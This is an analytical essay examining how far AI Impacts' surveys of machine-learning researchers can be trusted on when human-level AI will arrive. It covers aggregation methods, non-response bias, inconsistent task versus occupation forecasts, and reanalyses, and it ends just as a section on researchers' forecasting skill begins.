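# How far surveys of AI researchers can be trusted on when human-level AI will arrive

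## What the surveys ask and how the headline year is produced

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which researchers who have published machine-learning papers forecast how soon AI will match or outperform people. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other groups have polled AI experts on the same question since at least 2009, but no other series has run as long with nearly the same questions.

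Its most quoted result comes from the 2023 round, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers give unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The result reached a wider public through articles such as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The technology news site VentureBeat described it as a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

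The headline year, in the late 2040s, is one point on a curve that AI Impacts calculated from 1,714 people's answers to a carefully worded hypothetical question in October 2023. Coverage of this kind encourages readers to draw a broader conclusion, that the people who know the technology best expect human-level AI by then and that the late 2040s are therefore a sensible date to plan around.

### Who answers, and which questions

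AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by recent publication. For the 2023 round, it collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and emailed everyone whose address it could find. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so adding venues probably had little effect on the results.

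No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, most questions went to a random 5 to 50% of respondents, which let the organisers ask about more topics without making the survey longer for anyone. On average, 96% of those shown a standard question answered it. The 2,778 respondents cited with the 2047 date in news coverage are the whole survey sample, and about three-fifths of them answered the question behind the date. Because questions were assigned at random, this smaller group should not differ systematically from the full sample, but the estimate is somewhat less precise.

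The 2047 date comes from a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is demanding because it covers every task, including manual work, and requires machines to beat people on both cost and quality. The definition is lenient in other respects, because respondents were asked to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider only whether the technology is feasible. HLMI could therefore arrive years before employers use it.

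Respondents answering the HLMI question also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so they had to disregard the possibility that a war or a collapse in research funding might delay AI. The 2047 date is therefore probably earlier than the one they would have given without this condition. The wording doesn't specify whether a government-imposed slowdown of AI research would count as a disruption.

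A separate group of 774 respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). The survey counts an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that is true of every occupation. As with HLMI, the question is about feasibility. Respondents first forecast when four particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable, then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last and estimated a date for it. Their combined answers to the FAOL question give a 50% chance by 2116, and the gap between that date and the 2047 date for HLMI has itself become an objection to trusting the surveys.

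The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment-processing website. Each respondent received four of them, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. The survey defined "feasible" more concretely for these tasks, to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could get the task done within a year if it chose to.

### From three answers to one curve

For each milestone (a task, an occupation, HLMI or FAOL), respondents gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the questions for the entire survey. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

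Each respondent gives only three points on the timeline. Someone who puts the chance at 50% in 15 years and 90% in 35 years, for example, has given no figure for year 25. To fill the gaps, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a type of probability distribution for waiting times, to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two parameters determine the curve, the shape, k, and the scale, θ, which stretches it along the time axis. Because there are only two parameters to adjust and three points to match, the curve usually passes close to a respondent's answers without hitting all of them.

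Take two invented respondents. Ana gets the fixed-probabilities version and answers 5, 15 and 35 years. Ben gets the fixed-years version and answers 3%, 10% and 30%. A gamma curve with k = 2 happens to suit both of them, and for that shape the chance that HLMI has arrived within t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

Setting θ to 9 years gives Ana a curve that reaches 10% after 4.8 years, 50% after 15.1 and 90% after 35.0, all very near her answers. Setting θ to 36 years gives Ben 3.2%, 10.7% and 30.5% at his three dates. To combine the two, AI Impacts' method takes each future year in turn and averages the probabilities on the individual curves:

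| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 3% | 17% |
| 20 | 65% | 11% | 38% |
| 28 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 31% | 62% |
| 60 | 99% | 50% | 74% |

The last column is the aggregate forecast, and the headline year is the one in which it reaches 50%, here 28 years away. Ana's own forecast reaches 50% in 15 years and Ben's in 60, so neither matches the aggregate, and nor does the midpoint of their dates, which is about 38 years away. In the same way, 2047 is the year in which the average of all respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, so news reports are slightly off when they describe it as the year the typical researcher expects HLMI.

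Ben's case also shows how much the fitting step can add. He never gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI. His highest answer was 30%, at 40 years, and the 60-year figure comes entirely from extending a gamma curve past the last date he considered. Because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, the method cannot exactly represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the individual curves and combining them both require judgement calls. In the example, averaging Ana's and Ben's even-odds years instead of their probabilities would make the headline year a decade later, even with the same answers.

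The published charts draw a 95% confidence interval around the aggregate curve. The interval measures how precisely the sample estimates respondents' average opinion, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how much they agree. Grace and colleagues note that the interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, not because their predictions had converged. Individual forecasts for HLMI remained widely scattered.

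### How the date has moved

AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical from round to round, so the dates can be compared. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues does not belong in the series because it reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

| Survey | Respondents (whole survey) | Venues | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
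|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |

(The first write-up of the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave 2059 instead of 2060.)

The expected date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The expected wait shortened by about eight years over those six, only slightly more than it would have if progress had matched researchers' expectations. Then, in little more than a year, the date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety appeared between those last two rounds, but the survey cannot show which event, if any single one, changed researchers' minds.

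Grace and colleagues tested the jump among respondents who received the fixed-probabilities version and found it far larger than sampling chance would plausibly produce (p = 0.0001). Forecasts for narrower tasks shifted in the same direction, but by much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

A fourth round followed in December 2024, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026, and the subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of the forecasts already looks far too late. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until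 about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

The 2024 round makes 2047 out of date as a summary of what researchers think, however well it reflected their views in 2023. Even the newer answers were nearly two years old when they were released. That delay matters because the forecast shifted by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023.

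### What a reader has to assume

Treating any of these dates as the year when human-level AI will probably arrive requires three inferences, and each of the main objections to the surveys applies to one of them.

One inference is that the people who responded represent AI researchers in general. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If the other 85% hold different views about timing, the aggregate forecast describes a self-selected minority, no matter how carefully the answers were combined.

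Respondents with settled beliefs about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should give roughly the same forecast whether they are given a probability and asked for a number of years, or given a number of years and asked for a probability. In 2023, the group given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the group given years put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned at random, so the groups are unlikely to have really differed in outlook, and the wording seems to account for most of the gap. The published figure of 24 years combines the two results. The shift toward earlier forecasts is more reliable than the 24-year figure itself, because even the 34-year result was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

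The last inference is from what researchers believe to what will happen. AI Impacts makes weaker claims about this than those in the headlines. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

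## Do the researchers who answer differ from those who do not?

AI Impacts began the 2023 round with about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. 1,607 of the addresses failed, leaving 18,459 people who could have received an invitation. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question, which AI Impacts counts as responding, so the response rate was 15%. Another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing. The other 15,000 or so, more than four-fifths of those invited, never opened it. Their absence may have skewed the published date, an error known as non-response bias.

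Participation was probably lower still in 2024. According to the title of the results, 1,580 researchers took part, and AI Impacts wrote in an October 2025 FAQ that "tens of thousands" of people could have used a link in the 2024 mailing to explain why they were declining. If the mailing reached at least 20,000 people, at most about 8% of them took part, roughly half the rate of the year before.

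Other surveys of AI researchers have also had low response rates. Grace and colleagues give the rates for two of them, the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and a 2022 poll of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues. AI Impacts compares its own work with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was about 50% larger but had a response rate of only 4%. The oldest and smallest survey in the table had the highest response rate. Müller and Bostrom conducted it in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016).

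| Survey | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | tens of thousands | 1,580 | probably under 8% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | roughly 100,000 | about 4,250 | 4% |

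Müller and Bostrom's 31% response rate is an average over four groups that replied at very different rates. Among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 65% replied, compared with 29% of the 100 most cited authors in AI and only 10% of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The group most committed to the idea of human-level AI was therefore the most willing to answer questions about it. This is what one would expect if interest in the topic drives participation, though other things may have contributed, since the AGI conferences had taken place in Oxford, where both organisers worked.

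### How large the error could be

That suspicion came up in January 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had summarized the 2023 results there, and a commenter using the name lilly replied that a 15% response rate made the survey hard to learn much from. Medical journals often refuse surveys with response rates below 60%, lilly wrote, and the *BMJ* asks for more than 65%. Lilly also expected respondents to be younger, less well paid, more often academics and more familiar with AI Impacts than non-respondents.

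The dispute was mainly about extinction risk, but the arithmetic is the same for timing:

bias = share who did not respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 50% by 2047. Suppose the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond would have averaged 35%. The bias would then be 0.85 × 15, or about 13 percentage points, and the average for everyone invited would be about 37%. The aggregate forecast rises by about two points a year up to 2047 and more slowly afterwards, so making up 13 points would take more than six years. The average would probably not reach 50% until after 2053.

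The 35% in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Without any assumption about those who did not respond, the average for all researchers could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. If the 15-point gap stayed the same, raising the response rate to 30% would still leave a bias of more than 10 points, and even the journals' 60% would leave 6 points.

*The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) pooled 59 studies that had an independent way of measuring the bias, such as official records covering people who had not replied. It found only a weak relationship between a survey's response rate and its bias, so a cut-off of 60% is a poor test of whether to believe a result. Bias also varied a great deal between questions within the same survey. A small bias in one ESPAI question, such as the one on extinction, would therefore not guarantee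 a small bias in the question on HLMI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pressed lilly to say how large the bias might be. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. Christiano reasoned that for the true share to be 20%, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. He found that implausible for a survey advertised as about progress in AI. The largest demographic differences in participation were around 1.5 to one, and he expected differences of opinion to affect response rates no more than that.

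His method also works for timing. Suppose that every researcher either expects HLMI by 2047 or does not, and that respondents split evenly. If those who expect it were 1.5 times as likely to take part as those who do not, they would make up 40% of all researchers. If they were three times as likely, they would make up 25%. The invented example above, with a true figure of 37%, corresponds to a ratio of about 1.7. An error of that size is possible, but only if beliefs about timing affected participation slightly more than any characteristic that AI Impacts measured did.

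### What is known about the researchers who stayed away

A member of the AI Impacts team that ran the 2022 survey wrote that they had no data on selection bias and that he could not think of a good way to measure it. He was commenting on *2022 AI expert survey results*, an EA Forum post about the survey. A commenter replied that they could collect demographic information about non-respondents and check whether they differed from respondents.

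Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 survey. They used public information to work out, as best they could, each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year and type of employer. Industry researchers showed the largest difference, being 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

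These gaps affect the forecast HLMI date only if the groups also differ in their forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for most groups. Highly cited researchers gave much the same forecasts as everyone else, although that comparison included only 229 people and may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Women make up about one in ten of the researchers invited, too few to change the average forecast much.

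Region is the exception, because researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The published counts allow a rough correction. Of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, 624, or 39%, had studied in Asia. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the researchers invited is about 46% (39 divided by 0.84). Raising their share by seven percentage points, with a difference of 11 years between the groups, brings the average date forward by about 0.8 years. The headline date would move from 2047 to 2046, whereas critics of the survey expect a correction to make it later.

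The correction is small because reweighting rarely changes a figure like this one by much. If a group's share were ten percentage points too low, its average forecast would have to differ from everyone else's by 50 years to move the overall average by five years. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the EA Forum, asked for a proper weighted analysis but expected it to do little except widen the spread of forecasts.

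None of this accounts for differences of opinion between researchers with similar recorded characteristics. Two male academics in Europe might each have 300 citations, but one finds forecasts of human-level AI fascinating and the other thinks them a waste of time. If only the first takes the survey, a comparison of demographics will show nothing wrong, and weighting by gender, region or seniority will count his opinion in place of the second man's.

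Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI research, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling the questionnaire biased and talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. Worried that others had stayed away for similar reasons, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and there was no sign in their answers that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But three people are far too few to show whether non-respondents differ, and the 25 who still declined may well include the firmest sceptics.

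Zhang and colleagues used a regression on their 2019 survey to see which characteristics predicted taking part. A regression can separate overlapping influences, such as seniority and employer, which the simple comparisons in the 2023 survey cannot. Its main weakness is the same as theirs: it can only use what is on record about people who never answered. Of the three approaches, only Müller and Bostrom's collects the opinions of people who did not respond at first. A larger version of it, with enough money or persistence to get answers from a good share of a small random sample of these people, would be the most informative check that AI Impacts could add.

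### Which of AI Impacts' replies apply to timing

AI Impacts has answered the objection, most fully in its FAQ. In most of its answers, it defends one result, the median respondent's estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, against the charge that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Some of these answers work less well as a defense of the forecast date for HLMI.

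AI Impacts kept its survey invitation vague, describing the subject as "the future of AI progress" and leaving out any mention of risk. Researchers with strong feelings about extinction could not easily tell that the survey would ask about it. But the invitation did reveal that the survey was about the future of AI, so researchers could still decide whether to respond based on whether they enjoy making such predictions or regard them as empty speculation.

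Payment is a better defence, and it applies equally to every question. Before the main mailing in 2023, AI Impacts offered 5% of its addresses $50 or an equal donation, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Fifty dollars for about 16 minutes' work gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. It probably appeals less to well-paid staff at technology companies, which may help explain why so few of them responded.

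Lilly proposed inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace answered that the team had tried $100 the previous year and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly doubted that the drop was statistically significant, and Grace gave no figures in the thread. In the later FAQ, AI Impacts still lists paying some respondents much more than $50, and measuring the effect, as one way it could estimate the bias. The $100 attempt is weak evidence that more money cannot raise the response rate, and we can infer little from it about whether the people more money might attract would give different dates.

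In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022, so sceptics did not quit the 2023 survey in large numbers when they reached questions about machines that outperform humans at everything. The 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering possibly did so for that reason, but they are too few to change the result much. If they had all answered and given HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 30%, the overall figure would have fallen from 50% to 47%. About 30 times as many researchers never opened the survey, and the completion rate does not cover them.

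AI Impacts also points out that 15% is a normal response rate for so large a mailing. It cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and lower rates for larger mailings. Hamilton's figures imply a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Lilly replied that few of those surveys can have paid respondents as well as this one. Either way, the comparison is evidence of how competently AI Impacts ran the survey, not of how biased the responses are, since a survey with a typical response rate can have a large or small bias. The comparison with O'Donovan and colleagues has the same limitation. According to AI Impacts, they report no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias and excluded about 20% of completed surveys.

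The most persuasive argument in the FAQ is that the median estimate for extinction was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI. AI Impacts offers no matching comparison for HLMI dates, but a partial check is possible because only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, leaving them out would lower the average probability for that date from 50% to about 46%. This limits how much dedicated enthusiasts could have affected the average, but people with a milder interest in the subject might still have been more likely to open the email.

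### The organisers' affiliations and funding

Some critics suspect the organisers of biasing the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility in early 2024 that the AI Impacts survey leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Researchers who recognised the names on the invitation might have been more willing to answer if they shared the organisers' outlook, and people with that outlook often expect advanced AI to come soon.

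AI Impacts has some evidence against such a difference. In 2022 it sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group known for its warnings about AI) and none at all. Response rates before reminders were similar across logos, at 8 or 9%, and any differences between affiliations looked consistent with chance. Grace calls this an informal trial, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. It also measured only how many people answered, and two logos could draw equal numbers of respondents with different opinions, although that would be something of a coincidence.

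In response to concerns about its funding, AI Impacts says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone in particular. It also says that it spent much of the money on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. There is even less reason to suspect that funding influenced the HLMI date, because it is not obvious which date a funder would want.

Some researchers decline because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take part. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. The objections AI Impacts lists are that the survey might feed calls to slow AI down and that it draws attention away from present-day problems to long-term risks. Researchers with those views might well expect human-level AI later than average, but 12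 replies are too few to show how common the views are.

Non-response biases the trend in forecasts less than the forecast date itself, as Christiano noted in the EA Forum thread. If the same kinds of people decline each time, the bias is roughly constant and largely cancels out when one round is compared with another. The response rate was similar in 2022 and 2023, so the 13-year shift between those rounds is probably mostly a real change of opinion, though excitement over ChatGPT may also have changed who answered. Comparing 2023 with 2024 needs more caution, because if participation fell by about half, some of the movement in the forecasts could come from a change in who replied.

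## Forecasts for tasks, jobs and human-level AI that do not fit together

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date researchers gave for machines that can do every job was at least 69 years later than the date they gave for machines that can do every task. This contradiction would make the aggregate forecast hard to use even if every invited researcher had replied.

HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, so it cannot arrive before machines can do the hardest one. For any year t and any task,

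P(HLMI by t) ≤ P(that task by t)

If three tasks each have a 50% chance of becoming feasible by 2040, and progress on one has no bearing on the others, the chance of all three being feasible by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If all three are bound to become feasible together, the chance is 50%, the maximum possible. Real tasks lie somewhere in between, because an advance in AI usually helps with many tasks but not equally. HLMI covers far more than three tasks, so a consistent forecaster would normally expect it some time after the hardest single task.

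The same limit applies to averages. If every respondent thinks HLMI is no more likely than a particular task to be achieved by any given year, the average curve for HLMI can't reach 50% before the average curve for that task.

### The order of the 2023 dates

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, 38 pass this test. The exception is solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to VentureBeat, respondents gave AI an even chance of doing this within 27 years of 2023, and of producing publishable mathematical theorems, another of the hardest tasks, within 22. The equivalent forecast for HLMI was 24 years.

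The forecast that machines will solve an open mathematical problem three years after HLMI is only a weak contradiction. The gap is short, and human mathematicians may work on such problems for decades and fail, so machines could be better than people at mathematics without being able to solve one on request. But HLMI is also forecast just two years after machines can prove publishable theorems, which leaves little time for any harder task that the survey didn't list.

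The conflict is clearer for occupations. In Grace and colleagues' ordering, surgeon and AI researcher both come after the open mathematical problem, and therefore after 2050. Yet people already do both jobs, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do them too. Truck driver and retail salesperson come before HLMI, so respondents did not simply give late dates to anything described as a job.

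FAOL is further out still. If an occupation consists of tasks, HLMI brings FAOL with it, and FAOL should arrive at the same time or earlier. The results from all three rounds have the two in the opposite order:

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
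| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, Grace and colleagues give 2136 as the FAOL date for 2016.)

The 2024 round seems to repeat at least the smaller contradiction. Todd's figure of about 2054 for solving a Millennium Prize-class problem is later than the HLMI date from the 2023 round. AI Impacts summarises the newer forecasts as "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the HLMI date did not move later. This evidence does not show whether the gap between HLMI and FAOL persisted.

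The gap already appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so curve fitting did not create it. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 35% on average, against 12% for FAOL. On average, they gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years, but FAOL only a 25% chance within 50 years.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Half of the FAOL respondents gave no forecast beyond 50 years, and their median answer for 50 years was only 10%. The 2116 date therefore relies heavily on extending fitted curves into a period for which many respondents gave no forecast. When Adamczewski reran the original method, he got 2110, and the same curve did not reach 80% until 2843.

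According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), different people answered the two questions. They were assigned at random, and with 1,714 answers to one question and 774 to the other, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide. The comparison is therefore a fair test of researchers as a group, but it does not show that any particular person was inconsistent. Someone who expected HLMI in 2040 might also have given 2040 for FAOL. But the averages imply that many respondents would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions separately, unless they took the questions to be about different things.

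### Why the dates might differ

Respondents may well have taken the questions about tasks and jobs to be about different things. In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues called the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. People may think of a task as something short and well specified, and of a job as including unwritten duties, such as deciding what is worth doing and taking responsibility when it goes wrong.

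Some of the 2023 results support this reading. Respondents expected AI to be able to run a machine-learning study and write a conference-quality paper about it before 2045, but they didn't expect the job of AI researcher to be automated until after 2050. They know that job better than any other in the survey, and they evidently think it involves more than producing papers. If they made the same distinction when answering the HLMI question, 2047 is their date for machines that excel at well-defined work, and the FAOL question may come closer to what most people mean by human-level AI.

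The preprint also raised the possibility that respondents counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, given the answers about which job would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues sorted those answers into standard occupational categories. The most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, the group that includes surgeons, had 56. If respondents had expected robotics to be the main delay, they would have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing, and fewer mathematical ones.

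The preprint also suggests that respondents considered adoption when they read "full automation of labor", although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Specialists have made the same mistake. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". (Language models drafted most of that report, but its human authors checked it.) Adoption could explain a delay of some years, but it could explain a delay of 69 years only if respondents believed that employers would keep hiring people for two generations after machines became both better and cheaper. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found it baffling that anyone would expect the world to go so long without using such machines.

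The two questions also had different preambles. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the FAOL group could allow for wars and other disasters. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event and a disaster would rule it out for the whole period. For the preamble alone to explain why the average chance within ten years was 18% for HLMI but 6% for FAOL, respondents would have to put the risk of such a disaster at about 67%. The 20-year answers imply about 65%, so practically all of the danger would have to fall in the first decade. If disasters only delayed AI, respondents would have to think them even more likely. Few researchers can have thought disaster that likely, so the preamble probably explains only a small part of the gap.

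The order of the questions may matter more. The occupation questions that came before FAOL, especially the one asking for one of the last jobs to be automated, directed respondents' attention to the hardest cases. If that made their forecasts later, the FAOL date may be the more considered of the two, because a forecast about every job has to account for the hardest ones. But people who have just been looking for obstacles may also give them too much weight. The last-job question cannot explain the late dates for surgeon and AI researcher, because respondents gave those dates before they reached it.

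Another possible explanation is that many respondents have no settled view about when machines will match people, and make up an answer to suit each question. The 17-year difference between respondents who gave years and those who gave probabilities supports this, since both groups had the same definition of HLMI. So do the changes in the FAOL date, which moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier. Small samples probably added to these swings, as only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

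In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projected the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But that median is for a middling area, and HLMI also requires the slowest areas to reach human level, so the projection supports 2047 less than it appears to.

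Of these explanations, a narrow reading of "task" fits the most evidence, though respondents probably also lack settled opinions. AI Impacts could test the explanations directly by asking some people the FAOL question without the occupation questions, giving both groups the same preamble, and asking another group for both dates at once.

### AI Impacts' reply and the case for a single date

Grace and colleagues write in the published paper that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They call the result surprising, give both dates in the abstract, and count sensitivity to wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. In its FAQ, AI Impacts lists inconsistent predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, but adds that such sensitivity is not unusual and that it uses several wordings to reduce the problem. Using several wordings reveals an inconsistency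 that a single question would have hidden, but it doesn't show which answer to believe.

Most readers see only one of the dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but news coverage also favours the HLMI date. VentureBeat, for example, reported both dates but put the earlier one, for HLMI, in its headline. AI Impacts itself published only the HLMI date at first in 2022, because it had not yet analysed the FAOL answers. It warned then that the figure was "expected to be low relative to an overall estimate", but people who cite the figure rarely repeat the warning.

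Adamczewski's remedy is to pool the answers to both questions, which he did in a reanalysis that AI Impacts published on its own site. He resampled the FAOL answers so that both questions counted equally, and replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points. He also took the median probability in each year instead of the average. If three people put the chance at 0%, 5% and 70%, the average is 25% but the median is 5%.

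| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method (Adamczewski's rerun) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The flexible curves made little difference. Pooling accounts for most of the shift from 2047 to 2073, since Adamczewski's method gives nearly the same 50% dates as the original when applied to each question separately. The median has its largest effect at high probabilities. The pooled forecast reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI forecast, even though half its weight comes from the later FAOL answers. Adamczewski has moderate confidence in pooling but very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

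Adamczewski is most confident about the need to show how much individual respondents disagree. For 2048, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. Answers about FAOL alone are even more divided. For 2080, they cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of around 50% would describe hardly anyone. Part of the 1% to 60% range comes from question wording, because the range combines answers to different questions, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

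He argues for pooling mainly on practical grounds. People will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and if given two, they will pick the one that suits them. He also points out that AI Impacts already pools answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, even though the two differ greatly, so it can hardly object to pooling in principle.

The two cases differ because respondents who gave years and those who gave probabilities were dating the same event, under the same definition. Respondents who answered about jobs may have had a different event in mind from those who answered about tasks. If so, 2073 is the date of neither event, and weighting the two groups equally is arbitrary. A single pooled date also hides the contradiction between the forecasts, which is one of the most useful things the survey found. Reporting both 2047 and 2116, with the range of individual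 answers, is clumsier but more honest. The pooled figure still shows how much the headline date depends on the analyst, who can move it by 26 years using the same answers.

### Whether the changes between rounds survive

A constant inconsistency, like a constant non-response bias, should largely cancel out between rounds. Researchers did come to expect advanced AI sooner between 2022 and 2023 under both wordings, but the size of the shift depended on the question. Among respondents who gave years, Grace and colleagues found that the expected wait fell by about 12 years for HLMI (95% confidence interval 8 to 17), about 38 years for FAOL (13 to 62) and about 22 years for automation of the job of AI researcher.

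Sarma and colleagues describe the move towards earlier dates as robust across definitions of advanced AI, which is true for 2022 to 2023 but not for 2016 to 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved more than 20 years later. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds than in 2016, as did three of the four occupations. The date for the fourth occupation, AI researcher, moved earlier.

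## Does publishing machine-learning research make someone a good forecaster of AGI?

Even if every invited researcher had replied, and their dates for tasks, jobs and HLMI had all agreed, the forecast could still be wrong, because building AI systems and predicting when they will match people may be quite different skills.

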